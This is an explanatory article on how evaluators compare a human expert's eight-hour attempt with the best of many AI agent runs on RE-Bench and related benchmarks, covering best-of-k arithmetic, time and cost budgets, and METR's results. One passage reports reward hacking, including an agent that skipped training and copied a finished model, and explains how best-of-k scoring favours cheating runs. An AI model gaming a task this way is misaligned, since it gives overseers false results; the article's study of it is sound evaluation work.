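# Comparing one human expert's attempt with the best of several AI agent runs

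## What is compared when one expert's attempt meets the best of several agent runs?

Researchers often measure how well AI systems can do machine learning research by giving the same task to an AI agent and to human experts and comparing their scores. An agent is a language model plus software, called a scaffold, that lets it write code, run it on a real machine, read the output and choose its next step without human help. The expert baseline is the set of scores that people with the right background reach on the same task with nearly the same equipment. One common comparison is between a person's single long attempt and the best result from an agent's many short runs. The outcome then depends heavily on how the evaluator counts those runs.

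The tasks are open-ended. In one, the agent or person has to speed up slow but working low-level code for a graphics processor without changing what it computes. In another, which the researcher David Rein described in AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode, they have to repair a language model after the evaluators have shuffled the table of numbers that stores its representation of each word. Machine learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do decently at the repair task. Both tasks belong to RE-Bench, a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, including their ability to conduct AI research.

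Such a task produces a numerical score rather than a pass or fail. METR normalizes the scores to put different tasks on one scale. The starting solution scores 0, and a strong reference solution, on which an expert has spent much longer than eight hours, scores 1. People and agents can score above 1 if they find a better solution than the reference. In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution recorded in December 2024, Neev Parikh of METR explained that the designers wanted some progress to come quickly, so that the results would not all be zero, and wanted further improvement to be possible even after a full working day. A gain of 0.1 is therefore much easier to get near 0 than near 1. An evaluator can still convert the score to pass or fail by setting a threshold. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* did so in one analysis, counting 0.8 or above as success.

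According to Parikh, laboratories and governments want a human baseline for this kind of work because skill at AI research is an early warning. A model that is very good at it can probably help to improve itself, and that feedback could bring rapid growth in other abilities. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for this risk and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review and approve the published account. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a software framework for running agent evaluations. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on strong human baselines in research tasks, built its main agent on Inspect.

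The comparison is awkward because people and agents use their time so differently. Parikh reported that the human experts got little done in the first two hours, because they were reading and getting oriented, and then made steady progress. The agents of 2024 wrote a first solution within minutes, improved it within a quarter of an hour, and later tended to repeat themselves without making progress. They did better when they started over than when they continued, so evaluators split their time into short runs and kept the best one. This may be less true of newer models. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) found in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* that a recent model given 24 hours per task won medals more often in one continuous session than in a series of independent fresh starts.

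### Attempts, budgets and who does the picking

An *attempt*, or run, is one start-to-finish try at a task by a person or an agent, beginning in a fresh environment. *Best-of-k* is the highest score among k attempts at the same task. The *total time budget* is the combined length of all the attempts that count towards one score. In METR's DeepSeek-V3 evaluation, the best of two half-hour runs gave the one-hour result, the best of four gave the two-hour result, and the best of eight gave the four-hour result. By the same count, an expert who works for eight hours has the same budget as an agent with sixteen half-hour runs.

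The total should include the fifteen runs that lose. Parikh insisted in the interview that the evaluator has to pay for all of them, since otherwise there is no way to know which one is best. The budget is only a limit, though, and agents often stop well below it, so "eight hours of agent time" usually means the time the agent was allowed, not the time it used. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both agents spent less than half of their money for model use, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of seven machine learning challenges, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 used about half of its allotted time on average.

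The result also depends heavily on what information is used to pick the best attempt. *Oracle selection* uses the true final score, which the person or agent doing the task could not see. In *self-selection*, the agent submits the attempt that looks best by its own measurements. Brilliantov and colleagues report both. Their tasks have a hidden test set, so an agent has to rely on a validation score that it computes itself. They measure performance as the percentage of human leaderboard entries that the agent beats. Among independent attempts started from scratch, self-selection scored 6.8 percentage points lower than oracle selection.

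More attempts do not necessarily help an agent that chooses badly among them. When Brilliantov and colleagues ran three sessions side by side instead of one, the oracle figure rose from 69.3 to 71.8, but the self-selected figure rose only from 66.5 to 67.8, and the margins of error overlap in both cases. Choosing badly is less of a problem on RE-Bench, because people and agents can generally run a scoring command while they work. Parikh regarded being able to do this as a condition for using best-of-k fairly.

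### The arithmetic of several attempts

Suppose first that a task is pass/fail and that one attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Programmers call this quantity pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces it to Chen and colleagues' paper on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and stresses that it assumes the runs are independent. Sixteen runs that all make the same mistake give little more chance of success than one run.

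A second mistake, which is easier to miss, is to use an average over many tasks for p in the formula, when p is the success rate on one particular task. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) report in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that a small model, Gemma 2 9B, solved about 22% of a set of mathematics problems with one attempt at each. Putting 0.22 into the formula with k = 16 predicts that the model would solve 98% of the problems, but it solved 43%. Some problems were well within the model's reach, while others were nearly hopeless, and repeated attempts help very little with those.

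For tasks with a continuous score, the counterpart is the expected maximum of k draws:

E[max(X₁, X₂, …, X_k)],

where X₁ is the score of the first attempt, X₂ that of the second, and so on. In words: make k attempts, write down only the highest score, repeat the whole exercise many times and take the average of what is written down. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives both measures and the link between them. For scores between 0 and 1, the second formula is the first one averaged over every possible pass mark, and when the only possible scores are 0 and 1 the two are identical. Neither can fall as k grows. An extra attempt never hurts the side that gets it, so long as the picking is perfect, and a comparison with unequal k therefore leans towards the side with more attempts.

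How much best-of-k scoring favors the agent depends on how much the agent's scores vary between runs. An inconsistent agent benefits more, provided its good runs score high enough. For example, two hypothetical agents could both average 0.5. One scores exactly 0.5 every time, so the best of its sixteen runs is still 0.5. The other is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, so the best of its sixteen runs averages about 0.94.

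Scoring systems by their best run instead of their average can reverse their rankings. Walder and Karkhanis trained one copy of Gemma 2 to do well on single attempts and another to do well on the best of eight. The first was ahead with one attempt per problem (22.2% against 20.7%) and clearly behind with sixteen (42.6% against 48.4%). In *1GC-7RC*, where each agent made five runs per task, GPT-5.5 had the highest average on the graph-learning task, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best single run. On time-series forecasting, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average and Kimi K2.6 had the best single run. These comparisons all gave both sides the same number of attempts, but when a person is compared with an agent, the number usually differs too.

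### An invented example

On a hypothetical pass/fail task, an agent succeeds in 10% of its 30-minute runs and an expert succeeds in 60% of 8-hour attempts. All attempts are independent, and the evaluator can recognise a success by either the agent or the expert.

| What each side gets | Agent | Expert | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 10% (30 minutes) | 60% (8 hours) | Expert |
| 8 hours each | about 81% (16 runs) | 60% (1 attempt) | Agent |
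| 16 attempts each | about 81% (8 hours in total) | almost 100% (128 hours in total) | Expert |

The 81% is 1 − 0.9^16, and the "almost 100%" is 1 − 0.4^16. The verdict changes twice although nobody's ability has changed.

A modest number of extra attempts can change which side leads. The agent's success rate is 57% after eight runs and 61% after nine, so it passes the single expert attempt after four and a half hours. A second expert attempt raises the human success rate to 84%, which puts the experts back ahead of the agent's sixteen runs. But the experts have then used sixteen hours, and in that time the agent could have made 32 runs and reached a success rate of about 97%.

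The agent fails 90% of its attempts and the expert fails 40%, so the expert stays ahead when both get the same number of attempts. In an eight-hour block, the agent's runs all fail about 19% of the time, while the expert fails 40% of the time, so the agent stays ahead when both get the same number of eight-hour blocks. A larger study would make both results more certain, but it would not settle which side is better.

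The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent can recognise a success. If it could not tell which of its sixteen runs had worked and submitted one at random, its chance of success would fall back to 10%, a drop of 71 points.

### Equal in what?

An *equal-attempts comparison* gives both sides the same number of attempts, however long each attempt takes. It shows which side is more likely to succeed on a single attempt, which matters most where a failed attempt cannot be undone. Parikh pointed out that best-of-k assumes an environment that is easy to reset, and that some real work allows only one attempt, or very few.

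An *equal-total-time comparison* gives both sides the same total time, however many attempts they split it into. It measures what each side can produce in a given number of working hours. METR chose time as the common measure for RE-Bench mostly because it is easy to hold constant for both people and agents. The two sides may still finish at very different times, since sixteen half-hour agent runs on sixteen machines can finish in half an hour, while one expert's matching attempt takes eight hours.

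A third possibility is to compare what the expert and the agent achieve for the same amount of money. *AI agents that matter* argues that agent evaluations must control for cost, because calling the same model several times can raise its accuracy. ResearchGym limits each run to $10 of model use and 12 hours. Money is harder to equalize between a person and an agent than hours are. The expert's cost is mostly wages and the agent's is mostly model use, while both also need computing hardware, and Parikh said that a proper test would vary the spending on labour and on hardware separately. The result also depends on prices, so a price cut could reverse it even if the agent and the expert stayed the same. In the invented example, if an agent run cost one-eighth as much as an expert attempt, equal money would buy eight runs and a 57% chance of success, just short of the expert's 60%. At one-eightieth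 of the cost, it would buy eighty runs and near-certain success.

To tell which of these questions a study has answered, a reader needs to know the number of attempts on each side, their length and the rule for picking among them. Reporting rules can leave mismatched comparisons unexplained. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks evaluators to justify their choice of human summary figure only if it is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model. On that wording, an evaluator could compare the average expert with the best of sixteen agent runs without having to justify the choice under this item.

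## How does an equal-total-time comparison work, and what has it shown?

METR ran its RE-Bench comparison at several time budgets, from half an hour upwards. No expert worked longer than eight hours on one attempt, and the human scores for longer budgets combine several people's attempts, so the eight-hour comparison deserves the closest look.

### The tasks and the experts

RE-Bench has seven tasks, which Neev Parikh went through for The Cognitive Revolution. Two are about making code run faster. One uses the graphics-processor code described earlier, and the other uses a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further for a particular purpose) and must still produce the same trained model. Three are about reducing a model's prediction error, either by repairing the model with the shuffled table, by building a language model without division, exponentiation and other commonly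 used operations, or by working out the best settings for a larger run from small training runs only. The last two are about getting better answers out of an existing model, either by training the small model GPT-2 to answer questions or by writing prompts and software that help GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust.

Some of this is contrived, as Parikh admitted. For example, nobody at an AI company has to work without division. But the designers wanted problems whose solutions were not widely available online, and they wanted to see whether an agent could cope when the standard tricks fail. METR leaves the task of predicting settings out of its later reports because luck affects the results too much.

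METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 people with professional machine learning experience, most of whom did only one task. It recruited them through its staff's professional networks, from applicants for its research jobs, and by contacting graduate students, then matched them to tasks that suited their backgrounds. They worked on nearly the same machines as the agents and could use language models. The human scores therefore reflect experts who had access to the AI help of 2024, and unaided experts might have done worse.

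METR asked these experts to get a good score within two hours and the best possible score at eight, and it recorded both. This saved money, since one attempt gave two data points, but the two aims can conflict. Someone who cares only about the eight-hour score might spend the first few hours reading and then rewrite everything, while someone who also needs a score at two hours has a reason to take an easy gain first, even if it doesn't help later. METR acknowledges that having both aims may have lowered the scores at both points. Each agent run had a single deadline, so the agents had no such conflict. The comparison is therefore probably a little unfair to the experts at both points, though nobody knows by how much.

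### From a pool of runs to a best-of-k score

The evaluator first has to decide how to divide an agent's eight hours into runs. According to Parikh, the newer of the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet versions did better in 30-minute runs, and OpenAI's o1-preview did better in two-hour runs. Eight hours therefore meant best-of-16 for Claude, best-of-4 for o1-preview, and one attempt for the expert.

METR also tried two scaffolds. In Modular, which METR built, the model repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result. AIDE, which is open source, searches through a branching tree of solutions and edits a single file. Claude did somewhat better with Modular, and o1-preview did much better with AIDE. Trying several set-ups on the same tasks and keeping the one that works best gives the agent a small advantage that doesn't depend on k. I think this matters little here, because METR put limited effort into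 tuning and expected that more tuning would raise the agents' scores considerably.

The obvious way to get a best-of-16 score is to make 16 runs and write down the highest, but a single such number depends a great deal on luck. METR draws repeatedly from a pool of runs instead:

1. Run the agent n times on one task and record the final score of every run.
2. Draw k of these runs at random and keep only the highest score among them.
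3. Put the runs back, repeat the draw many times and average the scores kept. This is the average best-of-k for the task.
4. Do the same for the other tasks and average across them.

METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new pools at random from the real runs, repeating the calculation on each, and measuring how much the result varies.

Suppose an agent makes six 30-minute runs on a task and scores 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. There are 15 possible pairs. The 0.6 is the higher score in five of them, the 0.3 in four, the 0.2 in three and the 0.1 in two, and one pair consists of the two zeros. The average best-of-2 is therefore

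(5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0) / 15 = 0.33.

For any pool, sort the scores from the lowest, x₁, to the highest, xₙ, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The score xᵢ comes out on top when the other k − 1 runs all come from the i − 1 runs below it, so

average best-of-k = Σ xᵢ · C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed from i = k to n.

| Runs drawn (k) | Total time | Average best-of-k |
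|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 hours | 0.49 |
| 6 | 3 hours | 0.60 |

The agent's score triples between the top row and the bottom one, and all four figures come from the same six runs.

At k = 6, all six runs have been used, so an evaluator who wants an eight-hour figure has to allow the same run to be drawn more than once. Sixteen such draws include the 0.6 run about 95% of the time, so the average best score, 0.58, depends almost entirely on that one lucky run. The average can never exceed 0.6, although ten more real runs might well have produced a better score.

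METR's published eight-hour score for DeepSeek-V3, an openly downloadable Chinese model, would need sixteen 30-minute runs per task, but METR reports running the model five times on each. It does not explain the difference. Perhaps each of the five was a full set of sixteen runs. If not, METR must have drawn sets of sixteen from the same five runs, and 97% of those sets would include the best of the five. The "eight-hour" score would then be close to the best of five half-hour runs, or two and a half hours of work, and would probably understate what sixteen separate runs can do.

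At eight hours, k is 1, so the expert score is the average of the attempts, and this procedure does not affect it.

### What METR found in 2024

The agents led at the shortest time budgets. In half an hour they averaged between 0 and 0.2, when most experts were still reading. The experts' scores then rose much more steeply, and by eight hours the experts were ahead, with an average of 0.64, according to METR. The Cognitive Revolution reports that the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview agents scored between the 10th and 40th percentile of the experts.

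The agents' scores rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of their time budget. Going from eight runs to sixteen therefore raised scores about as much as going from one run to two, but took eight extra runs instead of one. Even with 64 hours, the best agent averaged only about 0.6, slightly less than the experts scored in eight hours.

The one exception was the graphics-processor task, on which o1-preview produced the best solution of any participant, human or AI. Comparing best solutions favors whichever side makes more attempts, but Parikh described o1-preview's solution as very good. A METR staff member later produced a better one by combining ideas from it and several people's solutions.

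Parikh was surprised by how well starting over worked. Sixteen fresh half-hour runs did much better than one continuous eight-hour run for all the models that METR tested. A few months later, METR saw signs of the same thing in another DeepSeek model, R1. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* describes how R1 failed to debug its own code over several tries, and METR suspects that it would have scored higher if it had started again.

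For the agents of 2024, then, best-of-16 was both a sensible way to use eight hours and a generous way to score them. The experts would have won by more if METR had insisted on one eight-hour attempt for each side. Best-of-16 was also wasteful, as Parikh pointed out, because the agents started each run without anything they had learned in the previous ones. He said in December 2024 that he would not be very surprised if agents matched the experts at eight hours by the end of 2025. He wanted to know whether they would do so with methods that work in general, or only with methods that need a task one can retry at will.

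### METR's reports of 2025

DeepSeek-V3, with eight hours per task, did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile in the same time. METR judged it level with Claude 3 Opus and well behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. R1, a version of DeepSeek's model that reasons at length before it answers, reached the 28th percentile, but METR gave it 16 hours per task, equivalent to taking the best of 32 runs of 30 minutes each.

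The increase from 24 to 28 is not good evidence of progress, because R1 had twice the time and four percentile points correspond to only two or three of the experts' attempts. METR's rankings are also inconsistent for differences this small. It ranks V3 slightly above GPT-4o in the summary of its V3 report but below it in the results section. The gap to the better models is much clearer, since both DeepSeek models needed 16 hours to do roughly what o1 did in one.

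Each run has a time limit, so the scores also depend on how fast the company hosting the model returns answers. METR used an outside host, partly to keep its tasks out of DeepSeek's training data, and noted that the host's speed varied over time.

Both reports contain a second measure, which soon became METR's main one. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks the model completes half the time. This measure counts every run as a success or a failure instead of picking the best one. V3's horizon was about 30 minutes and R1's about 35. V3 matched a 24th-percentile expert over eight hours but had only an even chance of finishing a task that takes an expert half an hour. These results are compatible because they come from different sets of tasks, and because the eight-hour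 result depends on the best of many runs, while the time horizon depends on how often a single run succeeds.

In 2025, METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models on RE-Bench combined with two other sets of tasks, and reported time horizons. In the R1 report, METR had also stopped using the RE-Bench experts' attempts to work out how long those tasks take, because it had collected those attempts so differently from its other human data that it trusted plain estimates more.

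METR published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4 April 2025. According to PulseAugur's *METR finds Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows strong AI R&D capabilities*, a machine-written news summary and so a weak source, the model performed comparably to human experts on a subset of RE-Bench "given sufficient time". The summary doesn't give the number of hours, so the result is weak evidence about equal time budgets. The forum post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* reports that in Anthropic's own test the model scored about 0.24 on RE-Bench, close to its predecessor and far below the experts' 0.64. Both results could be right, since the agent in the example above averages 0.20 on a single run and 0.60 when an evaluator keeps the best of six. It is unclear whether selection explains the difference for Claude 3.7, because the two tests may also have differed in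 tasks, time limits and scaffolds.

The evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini followed on 16 April. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports only the time horizons from it, about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. o3 did worse than other models on RE-Bench, which puzzled readers because its time horizon was the longest METR had measured. In the forum discussion *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, one commenter noted that the RE-Bench chart covered just five tasks, while the time-horizon chart covered almost 200, and advised against reading much into the RE-Bench result. That seems right, because with five tasks, one unusually good or bad result changes the average a lot.

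By then METR also faced the problem of reward hacking, in which AI agents sometimes get a high score by a method that the task forbids or that its designers never intended. Parikh gave an early example from the fine-tuning task, where an agent skipped the training and copied over a finished model. METR looked through some of the V3 and R1 runs and found no cheating, but in June 2025 it reported increasingly clear cases among recent models.

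Best-of-k scoring makes this worse because it selects the highest-scoring run, which may have reached an impossibly high score by cheating. If one run in twenty cheated and nobody noticed, 56% of sets of sixteen runs would contain at least one cheating run. In the o3 evaluation, METR scored successful reward hacks as 0, which removes the problem as long as the evaluators catch them.

### Whom does the percentile compare?

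METR's 24th-percentile figure ranks the best score from sixteen half-hour agent runs among the scores of single eight-hour attempts by human experts, so it doesn't mean that a typical agent run matches a slightly below-average expert. If an agent's half-hour runs had the same spread of scores as the experts' attempts, a typical single run would land at the 50th percentile, while the best of sixteen would typically land at the 96th.

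The calculation also works backwards. Suppose that on some task the agent's best-of-16 beats the 24th-percentile expert half the time. If p is the chance that a single run does so, then

1 − (1 − p)^16 = 0.5,

which gives p ≈ 0.042, or about one run in 24. For an agent with four two-hour runs, the same sum gives p ≈ 0.16, about one run in six. Two agents can therefore share a percentile although a single run by one of them is nearly four times as likely to reach that level.

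The percentile is a reasonable measure of what eight hours of work can produce. Eight hours of V3, divided up and scored by METR's method, gave about the same result as eight hours of work by an expert in the lower part of the range. The percentile is misleading if read as the quality of a typical run, or as a guide to what happens when only one attempt is allowed.

Even on those terms, R1's percentile is harder to interpret because METR's wording doesn't make clear which comparison it made. No expert worked for 16 hours, so METR could have compared R1's score either with single eight-hour attempts, which would make the time budgets unequal, or with the better of two people's attempts.

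The percentile also depends on which experts were in the pool. Parikh did not think METR had reached the best people in the world, many of whom work at AI companies or chip makers and were not available. He expected the agents' percentiles to fall if those people were included. A 24th-percentile attempt also does not necessarily come from a 24th-percentile expert. Most of the experts made only one attempt, so METR's data cannot show whether a poor attempt came from a weak expert or a good one having a bad day.

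### RE-Bench results since then

More recent RE-Bench figures come from the run logs that METR releases with its time-horizon work. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* collects them for 37 AI models on all seven tasks, with each run marked as a pass or a fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 45% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 about 62%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, about 97%.

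These rates are for single runs, so choosing the best of several runs has not inflated them. If a model passes 97% of the time, taking the best of 16 runs can raise its pass rate only slightly. The finding that experts lead at eight hours is about agents from 2024 and may no longer hold.

How the experts would compare with Opus 4.6 is less certain, because the logs cover only AI models. In its V3 report, METR counted a score of 0.8 or more as a pass, and the average expert attempt scored 0.64. This suggests that a model that nearly always passes would beat the average expert. But METR has since set a separate pass mark for each task, and some of these may be easier to reach than 0.8. Counting passes also ignores how far a score is above the mark, so an expert who scores 1.3 and an agent that barely passes are counted the same.

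## What does equal total time leave unequal?

METR measured RE-Bench in hours mainly because that was simpler than equalizing money. Neev Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that a person costs much more per hour than a model, so the two would sensibly split a fixed budget differently between labour and hardware. To equalize money, METR would have had to pay for expert attempts at many different splits.

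Equal time also gives each side the same machine for the same number of hours, whether it works in one stretch or in sixteen. Parikh was wary of comparing agents at 64 hours with experts at eight because the agents would have had eight times as much computing. With equal access, the two sides can still differ in how much of the hardware they use. Parikh reported that the agents often left their graphics processors (GPUs) partly idle, and he thought a simple tool for launching and managing jobs might help them.

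### What starting over costs

An agent with sixteen fresh runs has to read the task sixteen times, but this takes little time. Parikh said that models would typically write a first solution within about three minutes. If those three minutes cover everything involved in getting started, sixteen runs spend 48 minutes on it, a tenth of the eight hours. Four fresh experts with two hours each would have spent almost all of that time working out what the task required. Equal total time lets each side divide its hours in the way that suits it, which seems fair.

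The effect of losing what each run learned is harder to estimate. Parikh suggested passing information between successive or parallel runs, and expected such changes to raise the agents' scores. METR's eight-hour figures therefore probably understate what the same models could have done in eight hours with better organization.

Choosing the run length favors the agent. For DeepSeek-V3, for example, METR settled on half an hour after experimenting a little and looking at other models' results, while the experts all had eight hours. Part of this advantage is legitimate, since experts also decide how to spend their time. The rest comes from luck in which run length happens to score highest. Suppose three run lengths are equally good, and the measured average for each has a standard error of 0.05 on the RE-Bench scale. An evaluator who reports the highest of the three will overstate the agent's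 score by about 0.04 on average, which is as large as the gap between the best agent's 0.6 at 64 hours and the experts' 0.64 at eight.

Attempts with equal total time can also differ in elapsed time. An agent that does its runs in parallel finishes long before the expert, which is useful when results are needed quickly but doesn't help a laboratory with only one machine. Most experts worked their eight hours in one stretch, but some spread them out, and METR couldn't count any time they spent thinking about the task in between.

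### Experts with a language model at hand

The RE-Bench experts could browse the internet and use ChatGPT or similar tools, although METR barred people from using language models on its general autonomy tasks. Eight hours of expert time on RE-Bench therefore includes some work by AI tools, and nobody knows how much. METR didn't record the sessions. It has the experts' scores along the way and some notes on their ideas, but not full transcripts like those it has for the agents.

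The agents had internet access too, though they rarely looked anything up. They had no account for calling a second model, while the experts could use their own subscriptions. Parikh saw no evidence that a second model would have helped the agents.

The experts were writing unfamiliar low-level code against the clock, so they would probably have done much worse without AI help, as the interviewer assumed. But METR (2026), in a note on measuring agents by cost, cites a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues as evidence that people can do worse with AI assistance than without it.

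Whether the help makes the comparison unfair depends on what the comparison is for. A company deciding whether to hand work to agents should compare them with researchers who have the usual tools, because those are the researchers it employs. The result is less useful for judging unaided human skill. It also goes out of date as agents and people's tools improve. If an agent from 2026 is compared with the RE-Bench experts, those experts had the assistants of 2024 and might well do better with today's.

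### Equal hours at very different prices

An eight-hour agent budget on RE-Bench cost $123 on average, according to figures the interviewer read from METR's paper. That paid for 29 million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and half a million output tokens. The expert's pay is less certain. The interview transcript gives $855 and a ratio of 15 to 1, but $855 is only seven times $123. AI CERTS's *AI insights from 2024 benchmark launch* gives $1,855, which does produce 15 to 1, so the transcript's $855 is probably an error. AI CERTS sells professional certificates and is a weak source. Its article also claims that 25 agent trials cost less than one expert session, although 25 times $123 is $3,075. The $1,855 figure is credible mainly because the ratio in the interview independently supports it.

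For equal hours, the agent therefore cost about $15 an hour and the expert $232. The next table shows how many agent hours the cost of one eight-hour expert attempt would have bought. The expert's pay is either what METR actually paid or the $150 an hour that METR assumes for a junior AI researcher. GPUs cost $2 an hour each, which is the interviewer's rough figure, and no task requires more than six.

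| What the money covers | Cost of one expert attempt | Agent hours for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only, METR's pay | $1,855 | about 121 |
| Labour only, $150 an hour | $1,200 | about 78 |
| Labour and six GPUs, METR's pay | $1,951 | about 71 |
| Labour and six GPUs, $150 an hour | $1,296 | about 47 |

The best agent scored 0.6 with 64 hours, which is in the middle of this range. With equal money, the agents of 2024 would therefore have scored about the same as the experts, who were clearly ahead with equal time. With 121 hours, the best agent might have scored slightly higher than the experts, if its score had kept rising by the same amount with every doubling of time. This estimate is rough because $123 is an average across agents, and the best one may have cost more.

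Agents' cheap labour would matter less if they became expensive on longer work, a possibility Toby Ord raised in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*. An analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, finds that costs have risen only because the tasks are longer. On tasks that a current frontier model completes half the time, the model costs about 3% as much as a person, and that share hasn't grown as models have improved. The 3% counts only successful runs. If failed runs cost the same, including them would double the figure to about 6%, close to that of METR's agents in 2024, which cost one-fifteenth as much as a person.

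### What happens when money is the common measure

METR now prefers to compare agents and people by spending rather than time, provided that spending includes the cost of computing for experiments. Its 2026 note defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

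METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. It estimated that each 1% cut in training time takes people about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500. Six models then tried to improve a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 and five days for each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5's was $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8's was the highest.

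At the full budget, people were ahead whether the comparison was by time or by money. Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, five days of continuous human work would have sped it up by about 7.5%, and $10,000 worth of human work by about 4%. The human speedup is therefore five times as large as Opus 4.8's for equal time, but less than three times as large for equal money.

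Costs are also hard to compare. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, partly because METR gave each agent constant access to 32 GPUs, and METR suspects that the agents wasted much of that computing time. The human estimate leaves out computing, but this matters little because the two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on GPUs across all their records, which adds less than a tenth to the cost of their labour.

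The human hours are a larger source of uncertainty, since METR had to estimate them from what people remembered. The two contributors reported an average of 24 hours on each of six records. One of them also estimated that he spent around 500 hours over the year on background thinking and conversations. That adds about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, which METR's rate leaves out. The horizon is very sensitive to such choices. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120 and GPT-5.5 moves ahead of it with $160. If it costs $10,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, more than the budget for the whole run.

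An advantage of comparing by time in RE-Bench is that METR set the length of the experts' attempts in advance and didn't have to reconstruct it afterwards. Comparing by cost is closer to the decision a laboratory has to make, but only if someone has kept good accounts of the human work.

### Do benchmarks give agents too little labour?

A second complaint about the usual budgets is that they are too small for the agents. Joel Becker's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* (2026) argues that evaluators often stop paying for an agent's work long before its score stops improving. Becker, who works at METR, says the staff there expected the RE-Bench agents' scores to level off with more attempts, but when METR collected more data, the scores kept rising. By "adequate" he means that the agent can continue until it stops improving or, if cost matters,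 until it has cost more than a person would.

Becker's clearest example is WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine learning tasks. Each would probably take a person a few hours and therefore cost hundreds of dollars, while an agent's run costs a few dollars at most. He thinks recent models might get close to the maximum score if they had the same budget as a person.

In PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours on one GPU to turn a raw language model into one that does well on a given test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex models stop on average after two to four hours, although PostTrainBench reports that longer runs tend to score higher. The only human work used for comparison is the finished version of each raw model, released by its developer. These versions cost orders of magnitude more to make than even a full ten hours of agent work would.

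On WeirdML the agents have a small budget, while on PostTrainBench they leave most of theirs unused. A larger budget won't help an agent that quits early unless the scaffold pushes it to continue, as METR's did in the NanoGPT runs. In those runs, the newer models kept improving as spending reached thousands of dollars, which supports Becker, although the improvements were small.

The benefit of extra labour also depends on how the agent uses it. According to a note beneath Becker's post, the returns to methods like best-of-k are at best logarithmic, meaning that each doubling adds the same gain, as on RE-Bench, and are probably somewhat worse. If the scores of single runs follow a bell curve, the returns are worse than logarithmic. The best of 16 runs is on average 1.8 standard deviations above a typical run, and another sixteenfold increase, to 256 runs, adds only about 1 more.

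METR's NanoGPT note gives a further reason for caution. Even when an agent beats a person at $1,000, a second run won't double the gain if the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, because that run will mostly find what the first one did. Becker's argument is strong against benchmarks that compare a few dollars of agent work with hundreds of dollars of human work, but it is a much weaker case for giving agents more and more fresh starts.

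### Does splitting the time still help?

Splitting eight hours into short runs clearly helped agents from 2024. The best evidence on newer agents comes from Brilliantov and colleagues, who changed how the agent worked while keeping the hardware, time budget and model (GLM 5.2) the same.

One experiment compared a model that could only write code with one that could also run it and inspect the results. Both were scored on single solutions and on the best of several within six hours. Being able to run code made a very large difference for frontier models, larger than anything else in the study. But this compares two kinds of agent, so it doesn't settle whether six hours are better spent on one long run than on several shorter ones.

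The 24-hour experiment is more informative. Independent fresh starts did well early and then slowed. Three other strategies also used a series of shorter sessions but passed on notes from earlier solutions. The best of these finished 2.7 percentile points ahead of the fresh starts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 6.6, so the lead could be due to chance. On medals, one continuous session beat all four multi-session strategies by a statistically significant margin.

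Part of the continuous session's advantage came from choosing better among its own results. The result it selected fell 1.9 points short of its best one, against 6.8 for the fresh starts, presumably because it used the same validation procedure throughout. But the continuous session also had the highest medal rate under oracle selection, so better selection can't be the whole explanation. Brilliantov and colleagues read the logs and found that the agent typically built one general solution, then spent the rest of the run testing changes to it and reusing its code and partly trained models. An agent that starts again has to rebuild the solution, code and models.

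A continuous session costs more in model use because the agent keeps rereading its growing history. Model use cost about $12 for a continuous session and about $2 for a rival system that regularly opened fresh ones. Renting the hardware for 24 hours cost between $24 and $85, so the total bill rose by at most 40%. The smallest model tested, Gemma 4 31B, was an exception. It did better on average with a hand-built search than in a continuous session, though the medal rates were too close to show a clear difference. Weaker models may still need structure that stronger ones don't.

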